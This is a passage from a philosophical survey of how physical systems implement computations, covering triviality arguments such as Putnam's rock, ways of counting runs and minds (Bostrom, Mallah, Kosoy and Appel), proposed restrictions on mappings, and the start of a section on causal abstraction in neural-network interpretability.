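Their main example is a neuron in the locust's visual system that helps the insect escape approaching objects. It receives an excitatory signal that depends on how fast the object's image is growing, and an inhibitory signal that depends on the image's size. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues spent more than twenty years studying how it combines the two. Multiplying the signals fit the recorded firing rates, while adding them did not. In their model, the neuron's branches compress the excitatory signal logarithmically, the two signals add up where the branches meet, and the place where the neuron starts to fire applies an exponential function to the sum. Since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, the neuron as a whole multiplies.

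Fresco and colleagues focus on the place where the branches meet, which can be described on its own as either adding or multiplying. In their terms, the surrounding structures "tap off" the multiplication. Different surrounding structures could tap off the addition for another visual task. They speculate, without offering evidence, that this may happen throughout the brain, so that one piece of neural tissue serves several purposes through different readings. The brain might switch between the readings or use them at the same time.

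The idea is attractive because neural tissue uses a lot of energy, but one shared device provides less than two separate devices would. If two circuits read the meeting point at the same time, one as a sum and the other as a product, both receive the same quantity, so one value can't change without the other. Other parts of the neuron also have to compute the logarithm and the exponential. If the brain switches between readings, it reuses the tissue at different times, much as a person uses one calculator to add up a bill and then work out the tip.

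Studying the surrounding structures may not reveal the right reading, because if those structures also compute, their own computations may be ambiguous. Fresco and colleagues accept that in some cases researchers could establish only that one part computes a certain function relative to a certain reading of its neighbors.

### Would a thinking computer have many minds?

Stoica draws a much stronger conclusion from relabelling, based on a theorem about programs that keep their input in memory and run alongside a clock that never repeats. With n bits of input there are 2ⁿ possible runs. Each run preserves its own input, so no two runs ever reach the same state, and the clock prevents any run from returning to an earlier state. We can therefore swap any two runs by reading each state of one as the state the other would have reached at that time. Every transition still follows the program's rule.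 The new mapping covers every possible input, so it also meets the counterfactual condition.

In Stoica's demonstration, two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program tries only one division, in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then applies a decoding key to this result. The key for giving the other friend a 5-cent coin and the 25-cent coin subtracts twice the value of each, so the result becomes 60 − 10 − 50 = 0, which means that division is equal. Other keys give the results of all the other divisions. Stoica concludes that the program did all these calculations at once, in encrypted form.

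Next he imagines an AI that comments on the number it has computed, for example that seven reminds it of Snow White. Another key would turn the same final state into a comment about three and D'Artagnan. He argues that if the AI has a mind, it has a great many, none aware of the others. He then argues that human minds can't be computations. If they were, each brain would also have a vast number of minds full of nonsense, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a reader's mind to be one of the few coherent ones.

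The obvious reply is that relabellings are not further computations. Stoica's alternative runs correspond one-to-one with the actual run, so nobody can set or change any of them separately. They are like the OR reading of an AND gate, with a far more complicated set of labels. In the coin example, the key does the extra work, since it contains the coins' values and performs the subtraction. Stoica acknowledges that applying a key is equivalent to undoing the program's calculation and redoing it for a different division, and that getting all 2ⁿ answers requires 2ⁿ keys. If there is only one computation, there are not many incoherent minds either, and his argument about human minds loses its starting premise.

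Stoica anticipates a related objection, based on Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a computation match parts of the system. He answers that this requirement would rule out universal computers, which have to simulate machines with quite different parts. He adds that a server can process encrypted data correctly even though nobody without the key can tell what the data are. Both points show that a mapping may be indirect. But a simulator normally represents each part of the simulated machine in a systematic way, and the owner of encrypted data can decrypt the answer without redoing the server's calculation. In the general case, using Stoica's key requires running the program backwards, changing the input and running it forwards again.

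The reply settles how many computations there are, but not what they are about. If an AI's final state can be read as a thought about seven or as a thought about three, then even if these are two readings of one computation, someone who thinks that computation alone gives a mind its thoughts still has to explain why the AI is thinking about seven rather than three.

Shagrir's version of the many-minds argument avoids the reply, because his multilevel gates allow two readings where neither determines the other. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?*, he worries that the second mind would be deluded about the world and have no influence on what the body does. With three-level wires, the two automata would constrain each other on every shared wire. With four levels they could be fully independent, but then the case would closely resemble Chalmers's own example of a computer that runs two AI programs,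 except that the programs would share wires instead of taking turns.

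## When two runs of the same program count as two

When a computer runs two different AI programs, an observer can usually tell them apart. If the programs are the same and in the same state, an observer sees no difference between them. In the rewired box described at the start, each lamp changes once a second whatever the other does. If both lamps start dark, they always match, so anyone who sees one knows the state of the other, just as anyone who knows the AND reading of a gate can work out the OR reading.

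But switching off one lamp while both are lit puts them out of step from then on, which nobody can do to two readings of a single lamp.

### Processors in lockstep

The same goes for two processors that run one program in lockstep, with the same starting state and the same inputs. Suppose each has four equally likely states. Only four of the sixteen possible pairs of states occur, and the processors share two bits of information, which is all that either one carries. They still satisfy the whole definition of independence. Each could start in any state whatever the state of the other, and if a cosmic ray flips a bit in one, the other is unaffected. Even if a single cable feeds both, cutting one branch after the split changes the input to only one of them.

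So we have to judge independence by what happens when someone intervenes. Correlation is a poor guide, whether it's high or low. For example, the two readings of Shagrir's three-level gate share hardly any information about its output, but they aren't independent.

Extra wiring can make two runs depend on each other. Suppose a circuit compares the two processors, halts both if they ever disagree, and otherwise does nothing. A flipped bit in one processor would then stop the other, so the two no longer evolve separately and the runs are not independent. There still seem to be two runs, since each processor does the whole computation itself.

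### Splitting one computer into two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would not be wrong, because it would add no pain. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did could cause or prevent any experience.

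Unification would also undermine evidence. Suppose the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, a few deluded observers will still see a reading of 3.1 K. We can normally discount them because they are rare, but if identical experiences count only once, seeing 3.1 K is as common as seeing 2.7 K.

Bostrom found only one explicit opinion in the literature, Zuboff's, which favors Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps small matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argues that if you are one of these brains, you don't cross the table at any particular moment, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is, and that throughout the operation there are two lumps of brain matter,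 each with an experience.

He then asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and considers one of its copper wires:

1. Signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane running down the length of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet into the plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves far apart.

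If we do the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate, we end up with two computers. Bostrom concludes that the doubling happens at step 3, because imagining a plane changes nothing and step 4 only separates halves that already work independently. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs. He adds that Klein's dispositional account leads to the same conclusion, because the halves have no separate dispositions until the sheet is in place.

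The sheet raises Maudlin's problem again. It doubles the amount of experience without changing what the signals do, since no current was crossing the plane. Anyone who thinks that idle machinery can't affect an experience should find this just as odd. But they would then have to say where else the doubling happens, or deny that there are two experiences at the end.

The insulation could also go in one component at a time. At first there are pairs of gates, and the outputs of each pair rejoin before the next gate. Bostrom counts this as one experience, because a single gate does far too little to produce an experience. As the separate stretches get longer, one of them eventually becomes large enough to produce some experience by itself. From then on, that part of the experience occurs twice and the rest occurs once.

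### Fractions of an experience

The sheet could also run through the whole computer but leak, letting a signal cross with probability P at any given time. If P is 1, there is one computer, and if P is 0, there are two. If P is high but, by an extraordinary coincidence, the sheet blocks every crossing during one run, it is unclear whether the program has run once or twice.

Bostrom approaches this question by considering a single computer with unreliable gates that happens to go through exactly the right states. Each gate has a working core that a random device sometimes disables. If no device disabled its gate on this run, the computer ran the program. If some did, and the random outputs happened to be correct, the computer only mimicked the program by chance.

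In the hardest case, every gate is unreliable, with a 99% probability of giving the right output. We can imagine a series of computers in which this probability falls gradually until the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. The program runs at one end of the series and not at the other, and it seems arbitrary to pick a point where the experience vanishes. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls gradually while its quality stays the same. A computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, and one with a leaky sheet might produce some number between one and two.

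One objection is that an experience either occurs or doesn't. Bostrom answers that the physical system changes gradually, so it would be arbitrary for the experience to change all at once. In his sense, there is less pain when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. Another objection is that in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the program runs. He replies that we could then use fractions to make a vague concept precise.

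He uses the idea against an argument by Chalmers about replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips one by one. Chalmers thought it implausible that the person's experience would fade, because bright colors would turn dull without the person noticing. If only the quantity of experience fades, the colors don't turn dull, so there is no dullness for the person to notice.

But Bostrom gives no formula for the quantity, and the obvious candidates give very different results. If it depends on the reliability of a typical gate, gates that are right 99% of the time give almost a whole experience. If it depends on the probability that the entire run has no errors, a run with only a thousand gate operations gives 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A decline that steep is hard to distinguish from the sudden cut-off he set out to avoid.

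### Counting mappings

Mallah needs to count computations for a different reason. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. He hopes to explain why we see some results more often than others by counting the computations that make up observers who see each result.

Counting every valid mapping gives absurd totals. Suppose a computer's switches can take any whole value from −n to n, but the computer only sets them to −s or s, using the sign as the bit. A mapping must cover the magnitude s, but it can also cover other magnitudes and treat them the same way. If n is 3 and s is 2, it could cover {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3}. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, which is more than a million if n is 21. Mallah points out that a brain made of large switches would then be equivalent to a large population and could demand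 matching voting rights.

Mallah's remedy is to count the largest number of mappings that are all independent of one another. One of his proposed tests for independence amounts to free setting, applied to the starting states of the copies. The four mappings fail it because a switch at 2 is positive under all of them, so the computer counts as running the program once. Free setting would be too weak a test for the substates within a computation, but Mallah thinks it may work here because each mapping must already have passed his other tests. His alternative is to treat all the copies as parts of one large computation and require their substates to be independent.

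He also requires the copies to be jointly independent, not just independent in pairs. If three variables must add up to zero, we can set any two freely, but those two determine the third. Three mappings that each use a different one of these variables therefore count as two implementations.

Repeated runs are harder to count. Suppose that a system goes from A to B and then unavoidably does so again. This looks like two runs, but nobody can change the first A without changing the second, so there is only one if separate runs must have starting states that can be set independently. Mallah is undecided, because he finds it strange to ignore the repetition but suggests that repeating a calculation may not work out anything new.

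The lockstep processors raise a similar problem if both load their starting state from one disk. If the run includes the loading, changing the disk changes both processors, so free setting fails. It seems better to treat the run as starting after the loading, because from then on someone can change either processor alone. Mallah considers a looser test, under which runs with a shared beginning can count separately if they end in different ranges of physical values. He admits that this is somewhat strange, because merely copying a result might then create more runs.

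### Which programs a universe runs

Another theory starts with programs. Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output, as Vanessa Kosoy explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy and Appel (2021) developed the theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* for an idealised agent that treats itself as an ordinary part of the universe and locates itself by working out where its own program runs. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave the output of a program completely open.

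To make this exact, let y be a list of what every program outputs, and let x be a complete history of the physical universe. A hypothesis determines which pairs (y, x) are possible. Let α be the set of lists that physics leaves open. If we ignore probabilities, the central definition, called the bridge transform, allows a combination (y, α, x) if and only if

y is in α, and (y′, x) is possible for every y′ in α.

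In the full version, we may replace the lists y according to any rule and discard the cases where the new list is not in α. The hypothesis must always allow the resulting distribution, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The universe runs a program if all the lists in α give the same output for it.

Suppose that there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1:

| Device | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Can α contain both outputs? |
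|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp that shows the output | dark | lit | no |
| One lamp that never lights | dark | dark | yes |
| Two lamps, one on each lockstep processor | both dark | both lit | no |

In the top row, a lit lamp is impossible if the output is 0, so α can't leave both outputs open, and the universe runs the program. In the middle row, the universe need not run the program, but the definition also allows α to contain only one output. The original theory can therefore be used to show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this limitation by revising the definition to start from the combinations with the largest sets α.

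The theory has a broad standard for what counts as running a program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example that if the universe doesn't compute 7 × 9, nobody has ever arranged 63 items in a 7 by 9 grid. Such an arrangement can therefore count as running the multiplication. Which programs the universe runs also depends on the hypothesis's assumptions. If the agent is already certain of a program's output, the program counts as running regardless of what the physical world is like. Kosoy and Appel discuss this as a possible threat to the theory's objectivity but don't resolve it.

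The theory uses probabilities to handle unreliable devices. If a lamp shows the correct output 99% of the time, the distributions for the two possible outputs differ by 0.98, and the program runs with a probability of at least 0.98. This is the probability that the program runs at all, whereas Bostrom's fractions measure how much it runs.

The bottom row of the table has the same answer as the top row. Each list in α has only one entry for the program, so it can't record a second run. Kosoy accepts this, and told AXRP that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies, and perhaps they still do in the same room, but she sees no clear line between these cases and a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Copies with different inputs are still distinct, because the program has separate entries for a red room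 and a green room as input.

The theories disagree because Bostrom and Mallah ask what would happen if someone changed the physical state of one processor, while Kosoy and Appel ask what would happen if the program had a different output. A different output would change both lamps together.

Kosoy's series of cases is a weaker objection to counting than it looks. If the two results for each byte merge before the computer starts the next byte, Bostrom's treatment of paired gates implies one run of the whole program. How long two stretches of computation must stay separate to count as two is vague, but that doesn't make it vague whether two unconnected servers perform two runs.

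Refusing to count repeated runs also leads to the consequences that Bostrom found unacceptable. The agent's preferences depend only on which programs run and what they output, so an exact second run of a painful program makes nothing worse. Kosoy and Appel have a partial answer about the infinite universe. If everything happens whatever the agent does, its choice makes little difference, so that hypothesis has little influence on what it chooses. This gives the agent a reason to act, but it doesn't explain why copying a brain in pain would be harmless.

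### Thick wires

A computer with doubly thick wires has twice as much copper but no insulation between the halves. The three approaches compare as follows:

| System | Bostrom | Mallah, using free setting | Kosoy and Appel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processors in lockstep | two runs | two runs | the program runs, no number |
| One computer with doubly thick wires | one run | one run | the program runs, no number |
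| Thick wires with a leaky sheet | between one and two | one run | the program runs, no number |
| Thick wires with perfect insulation | two runs | two runs | the program runs, no number |

To get two runs from the thick wires under Mallah's rule, we would have to map the upper halves to one run and the lower halves to the other. But if someone gave the halves different voltages, current would flow between them and disrupt at least one run. We could restrict both mappings to states in which the halves agree, but then the two runs could never start in different states. Separating the halves with a leaky insulating sheet still wouldn't give two runs, because Mallah requires a mapping's counterfactuals to hold without exception. His count therefore jumps from one to two when the last leak closes, which is the kind of sudden change that led Bostrom to propose fractional counts.

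For Mallah, a wave's width does affect the number of runs when its parts don't mix. Short waves can behave like billiard balls, and colliding billiard balls can compute. Different parts of a wide wave may travel side by side for some time without disturbing each other, so each could have started in a different state and can count as a run. Background noise limits how small these parts can be. In a part of volume V, the signal is proportional to A × V, where A is the wave's amplitude, and the noise is proportional to n × √V, where n is the noise level. Keeping the signal far enough above the noise requires a minimum volume proportional to n²/A², so the number of runs that fit is proportional to A²/n². In quantum mechanics, the probability of a result is also proportional to the square of an amplitude. Mallah finds the match suggestive but says that many issues must be resolved before it could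 become a derivation.

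## Restricting mappings by simplicity, naturalness, function or meaning

Every false implementation discussed so far, from Putnam's rock to the log of button presses, has relied on an odd mapping. The counterfactual, causal and dynamical conditions exclude such mappings only indirectly, by constraining what the system would do, how its parts are arranged and how its states change. Other philosophers restrict the mapping itself, requiring it to group similar states, to be short, to be easy to apply, or to fit what the system is for, what its states mean or how someone uses it.

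### Grouping similar states

In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith adapted Hinckfuss's pail into an example about a vending machine, which Schiller recounts in *The Swapping Constraint*. The machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents, so it needs three states: empty, 5 cents in and 10 cents in. Suppose someone drops the coins into a bucket of water instead. Each sequence of coins makes its own pattern of ripples, and a device at the surface translates every pattern into "nothing", "a Coke" or "a Coke and 5 cents change". In effect, the device has a list of patterns, and the bucket behaves correctly for every sequence whose pattern is on the list.

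The ripples that count as "5 cents in" have nothing else in common. Godfrey-Smith concluded that implementation needs some constraint on which physical states we may group together, and physical similarity is the obvious candidate. The temperatures that count as "lit" are close together on a scale, but Putnam groups r₁ with r₃, even though a slowly warming rock changes more in two minutes than in one.

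Requiring grouped states to be similar is a poor guide to the number of computations, though. Both readings of Shagrir's three-level gate meet this requirement because each threshold groups neighbouring voltages, but the readings aren't independent. The wheel with six notches has two independent counters, and both fail the requirement because each odd notch sits between two even ones.

Requiring similarity also conflicts with a central idea of functionalism, that very different materials can have the same functional organisation. Even within one laptop, the same bit may be an electric charge in memory and later a magnetised spot on a disk. Schiller therefore replaces similarity with a test of exchange, in which two physical states count as the same machine state only if swapping them would not change how the system behaves. A real vending machine passes, because 5 cents in the machine has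 the same effect in the evening as in the morning. Swapping states in the bucket can lead to ripples that aren't on the list, so it fails the test.

A reviewer objected that two states assigned to the same machine state already lead to the same outputs, so swapping them could never matter. Schiller replies that the outputs match only because the list groups different ripples together, and that someone would have to rewrite the list after a swap. This reply works if the list stops after a few coins, as in Schiller's diagrams. But a list that covered every possible sequence would seem to already include the ripples that follow a swap, paired with the right outputs.

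Copeland proposed that an honest labelling must not be made up after the run and must get the counterfactuals right. In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz describes a wall that he thinks meets both conditions. Its surface receives the inputs, and he labels its interior one interval at a time, giving each new state whatever label the machine's rule requires. He can do this because he chooses the wall's states with the machine already in mind, and he blames this order of choosing for the problem.

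*When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (Scheutz, 1999) instead starts from physical theories. A theory of circuits, for example, describes a device by its voltages and currents, and we ask what function these follow only afterward. This excludes mappings that treat a rock's condition in the first and third minutes as one state, because no physical theory does so. But as Curtis-Trudel points out, electromagnetic theory doesn't determine how to group voltages, so the approach still allows both readings of the three-level gate.

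In *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001), Scheutz accepts that his definition of implementation can't distinguish some systems that are built differently but can match each other step for step, which computer scientists call bisimilar. Two processors that always start alike and receive the same inputs can match a single processor in this way, so the definition seems not to distinguish two runs of a computation from one.

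### Short mappings

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) chooses between rival interpretations by their simplicity. An interpretation maps the system's states to the machine's states, and the machine's inputs to things someone could do to the system. It has to be right about what the system would do in other circumstances, and it should be short compared with the computation. The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols.

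Suppose a machine has 1,024 states, no inputs, and a rule without any pattern. Writing down the rule takes 10 bits for each state's successor, or 10,240 bits in all. If a chip holds the state on ten wires, the mapping only has to specify where the wires are and that more than 1 volt counts as 1. That might take a few hundred bits, however complicated the rule is.

The rock has no such wires. To cover all 1,024 states, its mapping must either list the machine's state for each interval or contain the rule and use it to work out the state from the time. Either way, the mapping already contains everything we were supposed to find in the rock. The mapping for the log of button presses likewise has to include an instruction to count them.

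Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between memorising and knowing. A system memorises if its description gets longer with every answer it can give, and knows if its description stays the same length while the number of answers grows without limit. A list of the rock's states gets longer with every step, whereas the description of the ten wires doesn't.

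Simplicity doesn't tell us how many computations there are. Turning the AND reading of a gate into the OR reading takes one extra instruction, so both readings are short. We could instead measure how much a second reading adds to the first. In a comment on *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (Manheim, 2024), a reader suggests a ratio of this kind for deciding whether a sandstorm emulates a brain:

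K(record of the brain, given the record of the sand) ÷ K(record of the brain),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. A value near 0 would suggest that the sand emulates the brain, and a value near 1 that it doesn't. For the two readings of a gate the ratio would be close to 0, which looks right, since the second reading adds almost nothing. But it would also be close to 0 for two processors in lockstep, because they have the same record.

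Ordinary computers can pass a simplicity test even though they keep moving their data around. A list of where everything is at each moment would be enormous, but the mapping can refer to the computer's own pointers instead, which takes only a short instruction.

### Mappings that leave the system no work

A short mapping can still take a long time to apply. "Find the largest prime factor of the number on the display" is a short instruction, but it is hard to carry out if the number has a thousand digits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson therefore considers how much computation the mapping requires. His example is a waterfall that supposedly plays chess, where someone encodes a chess position in the water at the top and decodes a move from the splashes at the bottom. To test whether the water contributes anything, we can compare a chess program that can consult the waterfall with one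 that can't. Aaronson conjectures that the program without the waterfall would play equally well with about as much time and memory. If he is right, the encoding and decoding do all the computation needed to choose a move.

Manheim makes the same argument with whole numbers. We can match the first step of any computation to 1, the second to 2, and so on, just as Putnam matched steps to states of the rock. Nobody thinks the numbers compute anything, and the matching is possible only because someone ran the computation elsewhere. Manheim adds that a mapping for every possible program would require knowing in advance which programs ever stop, which no program can determine in general. That knowledge seems unnecessary, because we could extend the mapping one step at a time while the program runs.

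Some readers object that the mapping is only an interpretation and has no physical effect on the popcorn, the water or the rock, so if the popcorn's activity has the right structure, it has that structure whether or not anyone writes the mapping down. Manheim replies that the computing happened when someone made the mapping. Aaronson's comparison gives a better reply, because it doesn't depend on the mapping's history. Even if the mapping had existed without anyone making it, the waterfall would save a chess player no effort.

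The comparison also extends to two computations. Suppose one person wants the AND of two bits and another wants the OR of two unrelated bits. An ordinary gate can compute either, given the appropriate labels, but it has to run twice to compute both. The four-level gate computes both in one run. The number of runs therefore distinguishes a second computation from a second reading, as long as the two computations have separate inputs. The comparison doesn't apply to machines without inputs, such as the counters on the wheel.

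### What a system is for

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism with the function of processing its states according to a rule, where the rule doesn't depend on what the states are made of. "Function" here means what something is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A rock doesn't compute, on this account, because it has no such function.

Appealing to functions also helps explain how a system can compute incorrectly. *Review of Physical Computation*, Shagrir's review of Piccinini's book, lists miscomputation among the things an account of computation should explain. If a calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3, we want to say that it added wrongly, but under a bare mapping account it correctly computes some other mathematical function.

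A device can have two functions without running two independent computations, as the three-level gate does when it both sorts fruit and controls an arm. The account also has trouble with a chip that forms by accident and matches a factory-made one atom for atom. The accidental chip would produce the same outputs but would have no function. A defender can accept that it doesn't compute, though that seems a lot to accept just to rule out rocks as computers.

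### Carrying exactly the right information

Piccinini's later account, developed with Neal Anderson in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), excludes the rock without appealing to functions. Its central condition, physical-computational equivalence, is that the physical states must carry as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map to, "neither more nor less" (Anderson and Piccinini, *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*). Kersten (2026) explains in a review of the book that a mapping is weak if it merely matches states and lawful transitions, robust if it also meets this condition, and strong if an agent could also use the system to compute.

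The system with a clock and a dial fails this condition because its physical state carries more information than its computational state. When the clock is at 3 and the dial is at 2, the alternator is in state B and the latch is in state D. The dial reading shows that the alternator started in B, but the combination of B and D can also occur when it started in A. Kersten says that Anderson and Piccinini reject an argument modelled on Chalmers's construction because it violates the same condition. The rock fails too, since r₃ shows that its alternator has moved twice, while state A leaves open whether it has moved at all.

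On the three-level gate, AND and OR both fail the strict reading of the condition, again because the voltage carries too much information. An AND output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs, but a low voltage leaves only one, because both inputs must have been low. OR fails because a high voltage shows that both inputs were high. The rule for all three levels passes. On the four-level gate, however, AND and OR both pass if the inputs vary independently, because each bit then carries no information about the other computation.

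Anderson and Piccinini allow for such cases in their reply to Marcin Miłkowski's *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, writing that physical details can be irrelevant to one computation and relevant to another in the same system. One computation may also be embedded in a larger one.

This comes closer to testing independence than similarity or length does, but it has two gaps. First, the amount of information doesn't depend on what we call the states, so both readings of an ordinary AND gate pass. Second, the amount depends on which inputs are likely. If two people always send the same bits to the four-level gate, we can infer each bit from the other. We therefore have to assume that the inputs could vary separately, as the definition of independence already requires.

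Real hardware raises another difficulty, because a gate's exact voltage may reveal something about its inputs even when the output bit doesn't. The natural answer is to ignore small variations as irrelevant. Miłkowski considers ignoring inconvenient details an unpromising way to defend the claim that the rock or the log computes, because leaving states out could upset the match between physical and computational information. The log, for example, has no separate part that holds only whether the number of presses is odd, so nothing would be left if we ignored the rest.

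### What the states mean

Shagrir holds that a system computes only if its states represent something. He says rocks, stomachs and hurricanes don't compute, because their states have no meaning. Sprevak has defended a similar requirement. Michael Rescorla defends a more limited version, in which some computations require states with particular meanings and others require no meaning at all.

Curtis-Trudel cites Rescorla's point that two devices with the same causal structure can compute different numerical functions in different linguistic communities. Suppose a device reads a numeral and lights a lamp if the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The device tests whether a number is even if its users write numbers in base ten, but not if they use base seven, where "10" stands for seven, so the lamp lights for an odd number.

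If both communities used one device, it would compute two functions on this view. But the computations would not be independent, because every numeral one community entered would also be an input to the other's computation. Differences in meaning can therefore increase the number of functions a device computes without adding anything we could set separately.

Some computations seem to have no meaning, such as when a program sorts random strings of letters. One could answer that the program's states at least represent the letters, or accept Rescorla's more limited requirement. The limited requirement is more plausible, but we would then need another way to distinguish systems that perform meaningless computations from rocks.

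### Who uses the system

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, define computing as using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. They start from experiments. Let p be a physical system, R(p) its abstract description, H(p) what it physically turns into, and C the calculation that a theory prescribes. If the theory is good,

|C(R(p)) − R(H(p))| < ε

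for some acceptable error ε. Calculating from the description gives almost the same result as letting the system run and then describing it.

A scientist compares the two routes to test the theory. Someone who uses the system to compute already trusts the theory, so she skips the calculation. She encodes a problem in the system, lets it run and decodes the answer. Nobody can do this with Putnam's rock, because we don't know what each state stands for until after the run.

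Two people who each want to encode a problem need separate inputs, so they can share the four-level gate but not an ordinary AND gate, even if they label its voltages differently. The account therefore distinguishes two uses of a device from two interpretations of a single use.

Horsman and colleagues' account has difficulty with brains, because nobody encodes problems in them from outside. They require a "computational entity" but argue that it need not be human or conscious, or have any intentions, so an animal could be the user of its own brain. Anderson and Piccinini avoid the difficulty by requiring usability only for strong mappings. On their account, a machine too large for any conceivable agent to operate could still compute. Their usability condition partly resembles Aaronson's argument, because it excludes a system if the people or devices that encode its inputs and decode its outputs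 do part of the computing.

### Standards that vary with the inquiry

Sprevak has argued that theories of implementation defeat triviality arguments only with some drawback, and he tentatively proposes pluralism, the view that more than one kind of implementation is acceptable. Curtis-Trudel also doubts that we must choose just one. On his view, a system implements a machine only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states and assigns them values, and the purpose of an inquiry determines which schemes are worth using.

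A scheme based on causal roles explains well why two chips with different sets of basic instructions may need different numbers of steps to compute the same function. We need a scheme based on meaning to explain why a device computes one numerical function among people who count in tens and another among people who count in sevens. Curtis-Trudel doesn't see these schemes as rival theories. He admits that a scheme suited to computers might not apply to brains, so scientists with different schemes could talk past each other.

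*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* criticises Anderson and Piccinini for looking for a single line between systems that compute and systems that don't. They had compared the view that everything runs every program to the claim that a block of marble already is every statue a sculptor could carve from it. The paper instead uses Frege's comparison with a pile of cards, where extra ways of counting do no harm because they answer questions nobody asked. Anderson and Piccinini reply that each way of dividing the pile gives an objective count, whereas the labels assigned to a rock capture nothing about its structure or dynamics.

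They are right about the rock, but the dispute matters less to whether two computations are independent. Once two labelling schemes are fixed, physics determines whether someone can set the state under one without changing the state under the other. The purposes of an inquiry may explain why we chose the schemes, but the two readings of an AND gate still can't vary separately.

A contextual view of implementation is harder to accept when applied to minds. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer calls implementation an "observer-dependent" ascription. If that is right, and if running the right program is enough for having a mind, which Schweizer denies, then the number of minds in a brain would depend on who was studying it.

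### How the conditions compare

| Condition on the mapping | Rejects the rock | Accepts an ordinary computer | Tells two computations from one read twice | Does not depend on an observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups similar states | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Uses states from a physical theory | yes | yes | no | mostly |
| Is short | yes | yes | no | for large programs |
| Leaves the system some work | yes | for large problems | with separate inputs | yes |
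| Fits the system's function | yes | yes | no | disputed |
| Carries exactly the right information | yes | within tolerances | partly | yes |
| Fits what the states mean | yes | yes | no | disputed |
| Fits an agent's use | yes | while in use | with separate inputs | no |
| Suits the inquiry | not outright | yes | once the schemes are fixed | no |

Similarity is marked only "partly" in the last column because any two states are alike in some respects. Temperature is an objective scale, but someone has to decide to compare states by temperature. Physical theories narrow this choice but don't settle it, since several true theories can describe the same device.

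The length of a mapping depends on the language in which we write it. Translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of symbols, which hardly matters for a program with millions of instructions but can decide which of two mappings is shorter for a single gate. Measuring the work a mapping requires has a similar limit. Computer scientists usually measure how the work grows as problems get larger, but a gate with two inputs has a fixed size. We can still count the steps needed to decode its output, and the number doesn't depend on who counts them, but decoding may take as much work as computing AND from scratch.

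The disputes about function and meaning concern where each comes from. The functions of hearts presumably come from natural selection, which needs no observer, but those of calculators come from designers and users. The sources of meaning differ in a similar way. A touch sensor's voltage may represent touch because touch reliably causes it, while the numerals on a screen mean what people use them to mean. A brain has no designer to settle what its states stand for. In computer science, however, a computational model is mainly a blueprint for building and operating a system, according to *Computational Implementation* (2016), so designers have usually settled this before the system runs.

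If a system must have a user to compute, a server that goes on calculating after everyone who wanted the result has died may not count as computing. Defenders of this requirement could count the machines connected to the server as users, or accept that it no longer computes.

The rock gets "not outright" in the last row because Curtis-Trudel doesn't deny that it implements every machine under some labelling. He denies only that any of these labellings helps us understand the rock.

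## How interventions test whether a network implements an algorithm

A researcher can map a neural network's states onto an algorithm's in as many ways as she can map a rock's, but she can test far more of the counterfactuals with a network. She can run it on any input, overwrite any activation and observe the output. Many interpretability researchers therefore use an account of implementation called causal abstraction. On this account, roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effects as making the matching changes to the algorithm's variables.

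A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four items, and the task is to answer three questions: are the first two the same, are the last two the same, and do those two answers agree? The answers agree for "circle, circle, star, star", where both pairs match, and for "circle, star, square, moon", where neither pair does. Psychologists have long used versions of this task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals.

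The obvious algorithm has two inner variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two items are the same and 0 if they differ, B₂ does the same for the last two, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. But a system could instead find the answer in a long list of every combination of four items, so correct answers don't show that it makes two separate comparisons.

### A group of neurons for each variable

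The strictest version of the account is constructive abstraction. An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if:

1. each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups (some may belong to none);
2. a mapping assigns the activations of each group to values of its variable;
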